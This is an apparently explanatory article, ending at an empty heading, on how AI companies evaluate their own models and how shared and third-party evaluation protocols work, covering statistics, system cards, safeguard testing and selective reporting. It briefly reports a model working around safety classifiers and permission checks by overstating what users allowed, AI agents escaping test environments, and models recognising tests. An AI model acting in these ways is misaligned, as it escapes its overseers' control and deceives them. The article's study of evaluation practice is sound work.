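# Companies Testing Their Own AI Systems and Shared Evaluation Protocols Across Organisations

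## What is the difference between testing alone and testing by a shared protocol?

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so nobody can tell what a chatbot can do by reading its code. Someone has to give the system tasks and examine its output. The results help people decide whether to release or buy a system and which safeguards to add.

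Internal evaluation is testing by the organisation that builds or deploys an AI system, using tests it chooses. A shared protocol is a written test procedure that more than one organisation agrees to use or be tested by. It lets outsiders repeat a test and compare different companies' results, but the organisations involved must agree on many details that a company working alone can decide by habit.

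The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evaluation" broadly for any documented way of judging whether a system meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, and it measures specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds "verification" for confirming a particular claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. It uses "assessment" for evaluation, verification or both, and "audit" for a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to vouch for them.

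### One test, part by part

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can find security flaws in computer code, because a model that does this very well could help attackers. Its staff write 400 short programs, plant one flaw in each, and ask the model to name the faulty line. This description omits most of what determines the score. Those details belong in the evaluation protocol, the full written procedure for the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives guidance on writing a protocol. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

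A protocol first specifies the exact version of the system being tested. The model is the trained network, and the product customers use adds standing instructions, filters and tools. The same model can perform differently across hosting providers, because they set different limits on text length or store the model's numbers at lower precision. Testers therefore record the version, the provider, and whether the safeguards were on.

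The tasks have to represent the ability being tested. Finding a planted flaw in thirty lines of code is very different from breaking into a bank, and the company should define in advance which of the two it claims to measure. It should also keep the test programs private. If they appear on the web, a later model may be trained on them and score higher than it would on unseen ones. A shared protocol makes privacy harder to maintain, because partners who want to inspect the programs might also leak them.

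Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A clumsy prompt can make a capable model look weak. It is also easy to overstate a model's ability. If staff keep rewriting the prompt until the score on all 400 programs stops rising, the final score partly reflects luck with those programs. The International Network recommends splitting the test items. As a rule of thumb, testers explore with two to five items, tune on 70–80%, and hold back 20–30% until the final run. The company in the example holds back 100 programs.

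The grader is the person, program or AI model that scores the answers. Here a few lines of code can compare the model's answer with the right line number. If the company had asked for an explanation of how to exploit the flaw, a person or a second AI model would have to score each answer against a written scheme. If the testers used an AI grader, they would also need to check a sample of its scores against human judgement.

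Then come the statistics, beginning with what counts as a success. Imagine that the model has a 60% chance of finding the flaw on every attempt at every program, and that one attempt has no effect on the next. With one attempt per program its expected score is 60%. If the protocol allows five attempts and counts a program as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. If all five must succeed, it is 0.6⁵, or 8%. An attacker who can check each answer and try again cares about the 99%; a firm that wants a dependable tool for catching its own mistakes cares about the 8%. (Real programs differ in difficulty, which would bring the three figures closer together.)

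The protocol also has to state the uncertainty. Say the company allows one attempt, and the model solves 60 of the 100 reserved programs. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), about 0.049, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 50% to 70%. This formula fails when testers attempt the same program more than once, because five attempts at one program give less information than one attempt at each of five programs. NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models for such data in its report AI 800-3. These statistical models can separate the difficulty of the test items from chance variation between attempts.

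A pass mark lets a company base a decision on the score. In a test for a dangerous ability, a high score is a bad result. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, set such marks in safety frameworks, their published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the usual process is that a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards, and the developer then tests whether they are good enough. If the company in the example had set its mark at 65%, its measured score would be below the mark, but the interval would extend well above it. The protocol should settle beforehand what the company does in that case. It could treat the mark as crossed or test more programs, though halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many.

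The last step is the report, which should let someone who wasn't involved run the test again. It should include the version tested, the prompts, the settings, the test code, the scoring rules and the uncertainty in the results, along with complete logs of what the model and the grader did. It should also mention any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, since it might behave differently in ordinary use.

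If a second company adopts the flaw-finding test, the two companies have to decide which parts to keep the same. The International Network says the scoring should always be the same, so that a gap between two scores cannot come from the graders. It is harder to decide how to elicit each model's abilities. Using a single prompt for both models keeps the procedure identical, but the prompt may suit one model and fail to show what the other can do. Separate tuning gives each model a fairer chance, but a gap may then reflect the skill of the people who did the tuning. The right choice depends on whether the companies want to compare the models under equal conditions or find out the most that each can do.

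### Two meanings of "sandbox"

If the flaw-finding test lets the model run code, the company will want to keep that code away from its other systems, so it uses an internal sandbox. This is a closed computing environment that the organisation runs itself to try out a system before or apart from real use. Cutting off the internet also stops the model from looking up answers. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as having not only isolation but also means of monitoring the system, intervening, and preserving evidence. A sealed machine that keeps no logs may contain a misbehaving program, but a reviewer would have no record to check.

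A regulatory sandbox is a scheme, set up and supervised by a public authority, in which firms try out products under agreed conditions. In the European Union, Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act govern these schemes. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026) presents open-source software for the technical tests inside them, but a regulatory sandbox needs more than software. In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a shared testing platform with access controls, approval steps and audit logs. They avoided calling it a regulatory sandbox because it lacked a supervising authority and a formally agreed plan. A regulatory sandbox produces approvals, plans and reports, but as Singh and colleagues note, these cannot by themselves show that a system works safely.

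An internal sandbox is a place to run tests and a shared protocol is a procedure for running them, so a company can follow a shared protocol inside its own sandbox. It can also let an outside evaluator into the sandbox to run tests that nobody else has seen.

### Who designs the test and who runs it

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This is a complaint about both who designs the protocol and who carries it out, and either can change without the other.

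*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the test needs. The paper also divides design authority, because someone who contributes tasks may have no say over the scoring rules or what counts as harm. The table applies the simpler pair of questions to the main arrangements.

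| Arrangement | Who designs the protocol | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests its own system | The company | The company |
| A company follows a common protocol | Several organisations together, or a standards body | The company |
| Two developers test each other's models (reciprocal evaluation) | Each developer, for the tests it brings | Each developer, on the other's models |
| An outside evaluator assesses one company | Usually the evaluator; the company, where the evaluator repeats the company's tests | The evaluator |
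| An outside evaluator assesses several companies in the same way | Usually the evaluator | The evaluator |
| Governments test jointly | Lead institutes, with contributions from other members | Lead institutes and some other members |

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems in a reciprocal evaluation in 2025. The outside evaluator in the table is a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the system's developer nor its customer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes outsiders who repeat or review a developer's own tests from those who bring their own methods. Only the second group designs the tests. Some evaluators work by embedded assessment, in which they have access to systems, staff and documents much as an employee would.

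A common protocol can also leave much of the design to its users. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST has drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests, so they would follow the same method but end up with different tasks. At the other extreme, the developer neither writes nor runs the test, as in the NIST programme described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, which scores models on previously unseen test data.

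"Joint" in the last row of the table can cover very unequal roles. Adan and colleagues report that in the three joint exercises government institutes have published, the lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. Other members translated prompts, marked answers or wrote tasks, and some also ran models.

### Robustness and independence

Robustness is how far a result holds when the tester, the settings or the test items change. Two of the requirements that Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, set for tests of general-purpose AI bear directly on it. Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. Portability means that other institutions can run the test on their own equipment. Validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers intend, is a separate matter. A quiz about dangerous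 microbes might give the same score in every laboratory and still measure general microbiology instead of the ability to build a weapon. (The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" differently, for checks of a safety claim by methods other than the developer's own.)

Independence is the evaluator's freedom to choose tests, reach conclusions and publish them without pressure from the organisation tested. Adan and colleagues use a stricter standard that also covers pressure from whoever supplies the computing power or funding, and whether the evaluator could repeat the work and keep it going.

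A result can be robust without being independent. Suppose a second team at the company repeats the flaw-finding test with new programs and reworded prompts, and its score is within two points of the first team's. The result is robust, but the company still chose to test flaw-finding and leave out, say, the writing of fraudulent emails, and it could have withheld an embarrassing score.

A university group with no ties to the company might write 30 programs of its own, run each once with a single prompt, and publish without asking anyone. Nobody would have pressured the group, but its result would still be uncertain. If 18 of the 30 runs succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be about 42% to 78%, and a different prompt might change the score.

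### Soft law

Soft law consists of commitments, codes and standards that set expectations but that courts cannot directly enforce. For example, according to Paskov and colleagues, sixteen companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to consider the results of internal and external evaluations. Another example is the draft guidance on automated tests that the US institute opened for comment in January 2026 with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Organisations may adopt or ignore this guidance. Brundage and colleagues expect early norms of this kind to shape what later, formal oversight can realistically demand.

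## How does a company evaluate its own AI system?

A frontier developer tests a model during training and up to release, and often afterwards. It reports the results in a system card, a document published alongside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, has enough detail to follow one model through the process. The two names refer to the same trained network. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it directly. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house.

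### Choosing a version to test

Anthropic saves copies of a model, called "snapshots", at various points in training. It tests several of them, then bases its final judgement on the version it plans to release and on the trend across earlier snapshots.

Anthropic also makes a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards. A model that refuses to answer a question about viruses gets no marks, even if it knows the answer. Refusals would have lowered the scores on several of Anthropic's biology tests, so some of the published figures come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. This fix is reasonable but imperfect, because the helpful-only version still sometimes refused, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the released model's. Anthropic thinks the results still apply to Mythos 5.1, though with a little less confidence.

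Elicitation raises similar problems. The experts who tested the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry could generally use web search and research tools, and the model had extra time to reason. Better prompts and tools reduced some of its failures but didn't remove the gaps in its knowledge and ideas. On CoBench, a test of research work inside Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than the earlier Claude Opus 5, even though staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it tended to stop investigating sooner on the same computing budget. An outsider who saw only the two scores might have concluded that the newer model was less capable.

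### Comparing the results with a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

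For CB-1, Anthropic used three automated tests, each with a mark that it had defined as notable.

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All five criteria met for all ten pathogens | All five met for one pathogen |

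Anthropic has little confidence in the DNA test because its automatic grader may reject working designs and accept some that wouldn't work. The company plans to drop the test. Based on all its evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model "may cross" the CB-1 threshold and treated it as having done so, as it did with earlier models.

The decision on CB-2 depended much more on human judgement. Specialists tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the level of a world-leading expert.

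Another exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists with the model had largely closed the gap in expertise for this task, but still decided that the model fell short of CB-2 because it rarely produced new ideas, judged strategy poorly, sometimes misreported earlier research and gave overconfident estimates. Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology as a precaution.

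A further threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress. The most important evidence on replacement was the staff's experience with Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic also used CoBench, a test in which the model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date and must find the cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. To assess speed, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI and did not find one, but it has not published many of its measures because it considers them sensitive.

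Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. Once models score near the top of a test, it can't measure how much further their abilities go. In a test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of a model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because this test, too, appeared too easy for current models, and it used simulated targets instead of people.

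A company can set a threshold in advance and still have a lot of discretion in deciding whether a model has crossed it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) made this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, about the models that Anthropic released on 9 November as successors to the 5.1 pair. Mowshowitz agreed that the new model fell short of CB-2 but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer, and thought Anthropic had made the wrong decision on automated research. The evaluation organisation METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate of 1.9 is very close to the doubling that Anthropic had looked for in Mythos 5.1.

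### Testing the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum calls these tests of dangerous abilities "capability assessment". If a model crosses a threshold, the developer moves to a second stage, "mitigation assessment", where it tests the added safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the planned use.

Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers (programs that screen conversations as they happen) and controls on who can be exempt from them. The company also pays people who find ways around the safeguards, and it protects the model against theft. It judged the remaining risk low but not negligible.

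OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows in more detail how a developer tests safeguards. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it can work without human direction to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them.

OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It first switched off the public product's other safeguards so that they could not hide a weakness in the model. It then used a fixed set of prompts written by AI attackers. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which helps show whether the model could resist attacks in general or only the ones it was trained on.

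Other attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach. In these tests, Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. This rule is demanding because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰).

### Approval and publication

Approval happens in stages, because a company's own staff usually start using a model before customers do. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block internal use. Among other things, they check whether a model stays within what people have authorised it to do. Astra then went through a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerts people who can stop the work if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. AI agents got out of internal test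 environments in 2026, so companies need to check those environments too.

Outside evaluators contribute to Anthropic's decision to launch a model, but the company makes the final judgement about its thresholds. It publishes the system card when it releases the model. A company can revise a card later, as OpenAI did several times with the Astra card in September 2026, once to correct scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly.

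### What insiders have that outsiders usually lack

One advantage a company has over an outside evaluator is more time with the model. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three sets of tasks. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Anthropic's researchers had been using the model extensively in their daily work.

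Insiders can also follow a model across successive versions, whereas an outsider may get access to only one. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release. Some models never reach the public, and Anthropic's risk report includes two that the company had no plans to release.

Training data and internal logs can reveal behaviour that a short test would miss. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's training environments for signs that the model was lying or exploiting flaws in the scoring. It also monitored the model while staff used it, and found rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These cases made up fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. Even at a rate of exactly one in 10,000, an outsider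 who examined 3,000 outputs from similar work would have only about a 26% chance of seeing at least one case.

Finally, the developer can fix a fault as soon as somebody finds it. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, describes an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It gained access to a later OpenAI model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Versions with all their production safeguards refused throughout, so the fault affected one layer of protection. SecureBio could not change the model itself, but OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corrected model refused every request in that test. OpenAI released the model publicly on 17 November.

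### Why companies bring in outsiders

A company's AI system still needs outside testing even though insiders know it well, partly because the company has an interest in the result. The Frontier Model Forum lists three purposes for outside testing, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's own work. The outsider can rerun a test, review its design, or examine whether the results justify the company's conclusions. The Forum suggests repeating the tests that matter most, such as those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold. To repeat a test, the outsider needs almost the same version of the model, along with the exact prompts and scoring rules. Developers may be unable to share all of this without revealing trade secrets or dangerous information. Reviewing a test's design requires less access to the model.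 A reviewer could ask whether a set of hacking puzzles measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles. But a design review won't reveal mistakes the testers made when they ran the test.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is an example of what the Forum calls robustness, because SecureBio used its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics worked with Anthropic on two tests of biological design, one of which compared the model with 57 human participants. SecureBio has also done this kind of work, co-developing the virology tasks that Anthropic used for CB-1.

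Readers of a system card can easily confuse evidence about a model's abilities with verification that a company complied with its own policy thresholds. Anthropic wrote that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own assessment of automated research. METR had gathered evidence about the model's research abilities but stated that its work wasn't meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Their agreement is useful evidence, but it isn't an outside check of Anthropic's decision.

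### How much the frameworks leave to the company

Developers have kept a lot of freedom to decide when to involve outsiders. The web page for Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". OpenAI promised in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", if it judged that a release called for deeper testing. Anthropic engages outside evaluators under a separate compliance framework, which sets out how it meets its legal obligations. Anthropic also reserves the right to skip some of the more laborious work, such as trials of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, when a new model doesn't advance the frontier.

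Some flexibility makes sense because a minor update may not need months of expert testing, and few organisations can do that testing. But an outsider can't easily show that a company has broken a promise to do what is "appropriate".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines how firm such promises are. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. For each of the 780 scores, the paper gives the reasoning and quotes the relevant passages so that readers can check the judgement.

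Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so workable examples already exist for much of what the companies lack. Independent checks within the companies were especially weak. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

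The scores measure companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promised. They also depend on the researchers' choice of criteria, and some frameworks have changed since they were scored. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, with a new section on governance. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomed the stronger security standard but called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's continued reliance on the company's internal judgement.

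## How reliable are a company's results about its own system?

A company can run its tests honestly and report every number accurately but still give readers the wrong idea of its system, because it decides which tests to run, how much effort to put into each, when to stop and what to publish. People who hope for a particular answer tend to make these decisions in ways that favour that answer, often without noticing.

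The result a company hopes for depends on the test. High scores in mathematics or programming help sell a model, but a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge may oblige the company to add safeguards or delay the release, so a low score is more convenient. Some abilities create both pressures. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, attracts customers who want to protect their software but also brings the model closer to the company's cybersecurity threshold.

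Public bodies face similar temptations. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) discusses a 1993 US law that required federal agencies to set goals and report whether they had met them. When the government tried to link budgets to the results, agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

### How an honest test can mislead

The easiest way to get a good result is to choose a favourable test. A company launching a model can report only the benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring) on which the model does well, and outsiders can't easily tell why a score is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older benchmarks. The best models already score near the top of both, which is a good reason to drop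 them, but the paper adds that developers might also omit a benchmark because of cost or strategy.

Companies also choose what to compare their models with. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developers reran the rival models under one common set-up in only eight of the reports. They copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. A developer that copies scores may be comparing a carefully tuned run of its own model with a careless run of someone else's.

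Tuning a model to an in-house test can inflate its score, just as tuning a prompt can, because the model gradually becomes better at the test than at the work the test represents. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a more direct version, in which developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test items, with an effect similar to memorising the answers. The paper also discusses FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. OpenAI had paid for the problems to be written, and both OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept the payment secret until the release. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

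In tests for dangerous abilities, the more likely error is weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out everything the model can do. Engineers look for a bug when a model scores unexpectedly low on programming, but staff have less reason to try better prompts and tools after a low score on a bioweapons test, because that score makes it easier to release the model on time. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, changing only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, moved scores on a programming benchmark by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A difference of that size could easily determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

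A company can also stop testing when the result suits it. Suppose a model's true score is 60% and the company wants to advertise 65%. If it tests the model on 400 items and checks the score only at the end, it has about a 2% chance of reaching 65% by luck. If it checks after every 100 items and stops as soon as the score reaches 65%, the chance is about 22%. The same bias arises less formally when staff search a disappointing result for mistakes but accept a pleasing one straight away.

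Finally, a company may publish only some of its results. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can rarely judge from public information whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. One remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the test plan before running the test, so that readers can compare the plan with the results. Preregistration is very rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a database covering 635 benchmarks, and none of the records contained a link to a preregistration.

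### The best of ten

Selective publication can raise a score even when the candidates are equally good. For example, a company might train ten variants of a model that would each score 60% on an unlimited number of test items, give all ten a 400-item test, and publish the best score.

Suppose a company tests ten variants of its system on 400 items each, and every variant has a true accuracy of 60%. The standard error of each score is about 2.4 percentage points, so the scores will differ by chance. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its highest-scoring variant to score nearly 64%. If it tested that variant again on 400 new items, it should expect 60%.

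| Variants tested | Expected highest score | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 10 | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| 27 | 64.9% | 55.1% |

The last column matters for tests of dangerous abilities. If the company's threshold were 58%, all ten variants would truly be above it, but the lowest of the ten scores would fall below it about 90% of the time.

These figures assume that the variants' errors are independent. Variants that take the same test will often get the same items wrong, so their scores move together and picking the best one gains less. A longer test also reduces the expected gain, which is about half as large for ten variants when the test has 1,600 items. In practice, variants also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly real and partly luck. Testing the winner on new items shows how much of the lead remains.

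### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. An AI model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

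*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased variants. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its release of Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested 10 between January and March that year. A developer could see how its variants scored, release one and leave the other scores unpublished. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

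To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different variants of a larger model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports simulations, which are less convincing. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new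 votes come in. It added that any provider could test variants privately if the site had capacity, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024.

LMArena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the gap between them is due to chance. This is correct, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores benefits from that chance. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so the best of ten identical copies would start about 17 points too high on average. LMArena is right that this advantage fades. The expected error halves once the released model has collected as many new votes as it had during testing.

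The case is harder to judge when the variants really differ. LMArena thinks developers benefit from finding out which of their models people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that developers end up with models that please Arena voters without being better at much else. In one experiment, Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed items and an AI judge, so it can't show what would happen on the live site. Singh's paper does report a very high correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena, but neither side had tested the trained model on the Arena itself.

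Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first reply had left out the most interesting point, that developers could hide their weaker scores. LMArena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, the new model's score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

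### Do developers' scores hold up when outsiders repeat the test?

Outsiders can check a published score by running the same benchmark. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by a single research fellow, collected 194 cases in which a developer and an independent evaluator had both tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5 to 6.6. The gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers.

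Epoch AI's check of reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, was more favourable to developers. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the developer's reported score with the score from its own runs. No difference was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and the average was less than one point. Epoch AI's standard errors were 2–3 points, so a comparison for one model could easily have missed a gap of four points. But if all eight developers had overstated their scores by five points, the average difference would almost certainly have shown it.

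The two findings are compatible. GPQA Diamond is simple to run, whereas SPAR compared results on 15 benchmarks, and more complicated tests leave more room for differences in method. SPAR also used an AI model to match the names of models and benchmarks and, where records were incomplete, to judge whether the two sides had used the same procedure. SPAR's *How We Built This* lists selection bias among its limitations and mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method.

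Some of the five-point gap may also arise because outsiders' scores are too low. When Epoch AI ran models through different hosting companies, some of the companies returned errors or cut answers short. The developer Minimax reported a 23-point difference on one benchmark between its own connection software and a standard alternative. Outsiders also have to find the settings that suit a model, which its developer already knows. The gap between two scores is therefore not enough to determine which is more accurate.

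*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for bias by comparing estimates of models' abilities from nine benchmarks that frontier developers had publicly reported with estimates from ten that they had not. If developers had trained their models to do well on the tests they advertise, the reported benchmarks should make those models look better. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this, or of strategic reporting.

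In the *Evaluation Cards* database, 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark have results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Readers usually can't find out why. In the 180 pairings reported by both the developer and an outsider, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained about 17% of them.

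A reader can still learn something from an unchecked score. As Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues, a large lead on a benchmark is good evidence that a model is better, but differences in method and selective reporting can outweigh a small lead.

### What companies leave out

Comparing scores can't reveal bias in what a company leaves out of its reports. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined reporting on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each report's coverage of a topic from 0 (no mention) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations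 averaged 2.64.

This comparison makes developers look worse than it should. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias would naturally describe its bias tests in detail, while a developer's report has to cover the whole model. The scores also measure whether a report gives details of an evaluation, so a badly designed test can get a 3.

The trend over time is stronger evidence because it shows how developers' reporting has changed from their own earlier reports. Reporting on environmental impact fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. Meta described its bias tests well for models up to Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release in the study. The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't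 want to look bad. Another said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing for bias themselves, but they can't work out a company's energy use or its treatment of data workers without information from the company.

Reports on dangerous abilities have gaps as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting checklist called STREAM. One missing item was a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The paper acknowledges that developers may not have thought of including this or may have had practical reasons to leave it out. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's decision on CB-2. The omission is especially unhelpful for dangerous abilities because the outside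 reruns described above mostly cover skills that companies like to advertise, so they can't show whether companies understate the dangerous ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

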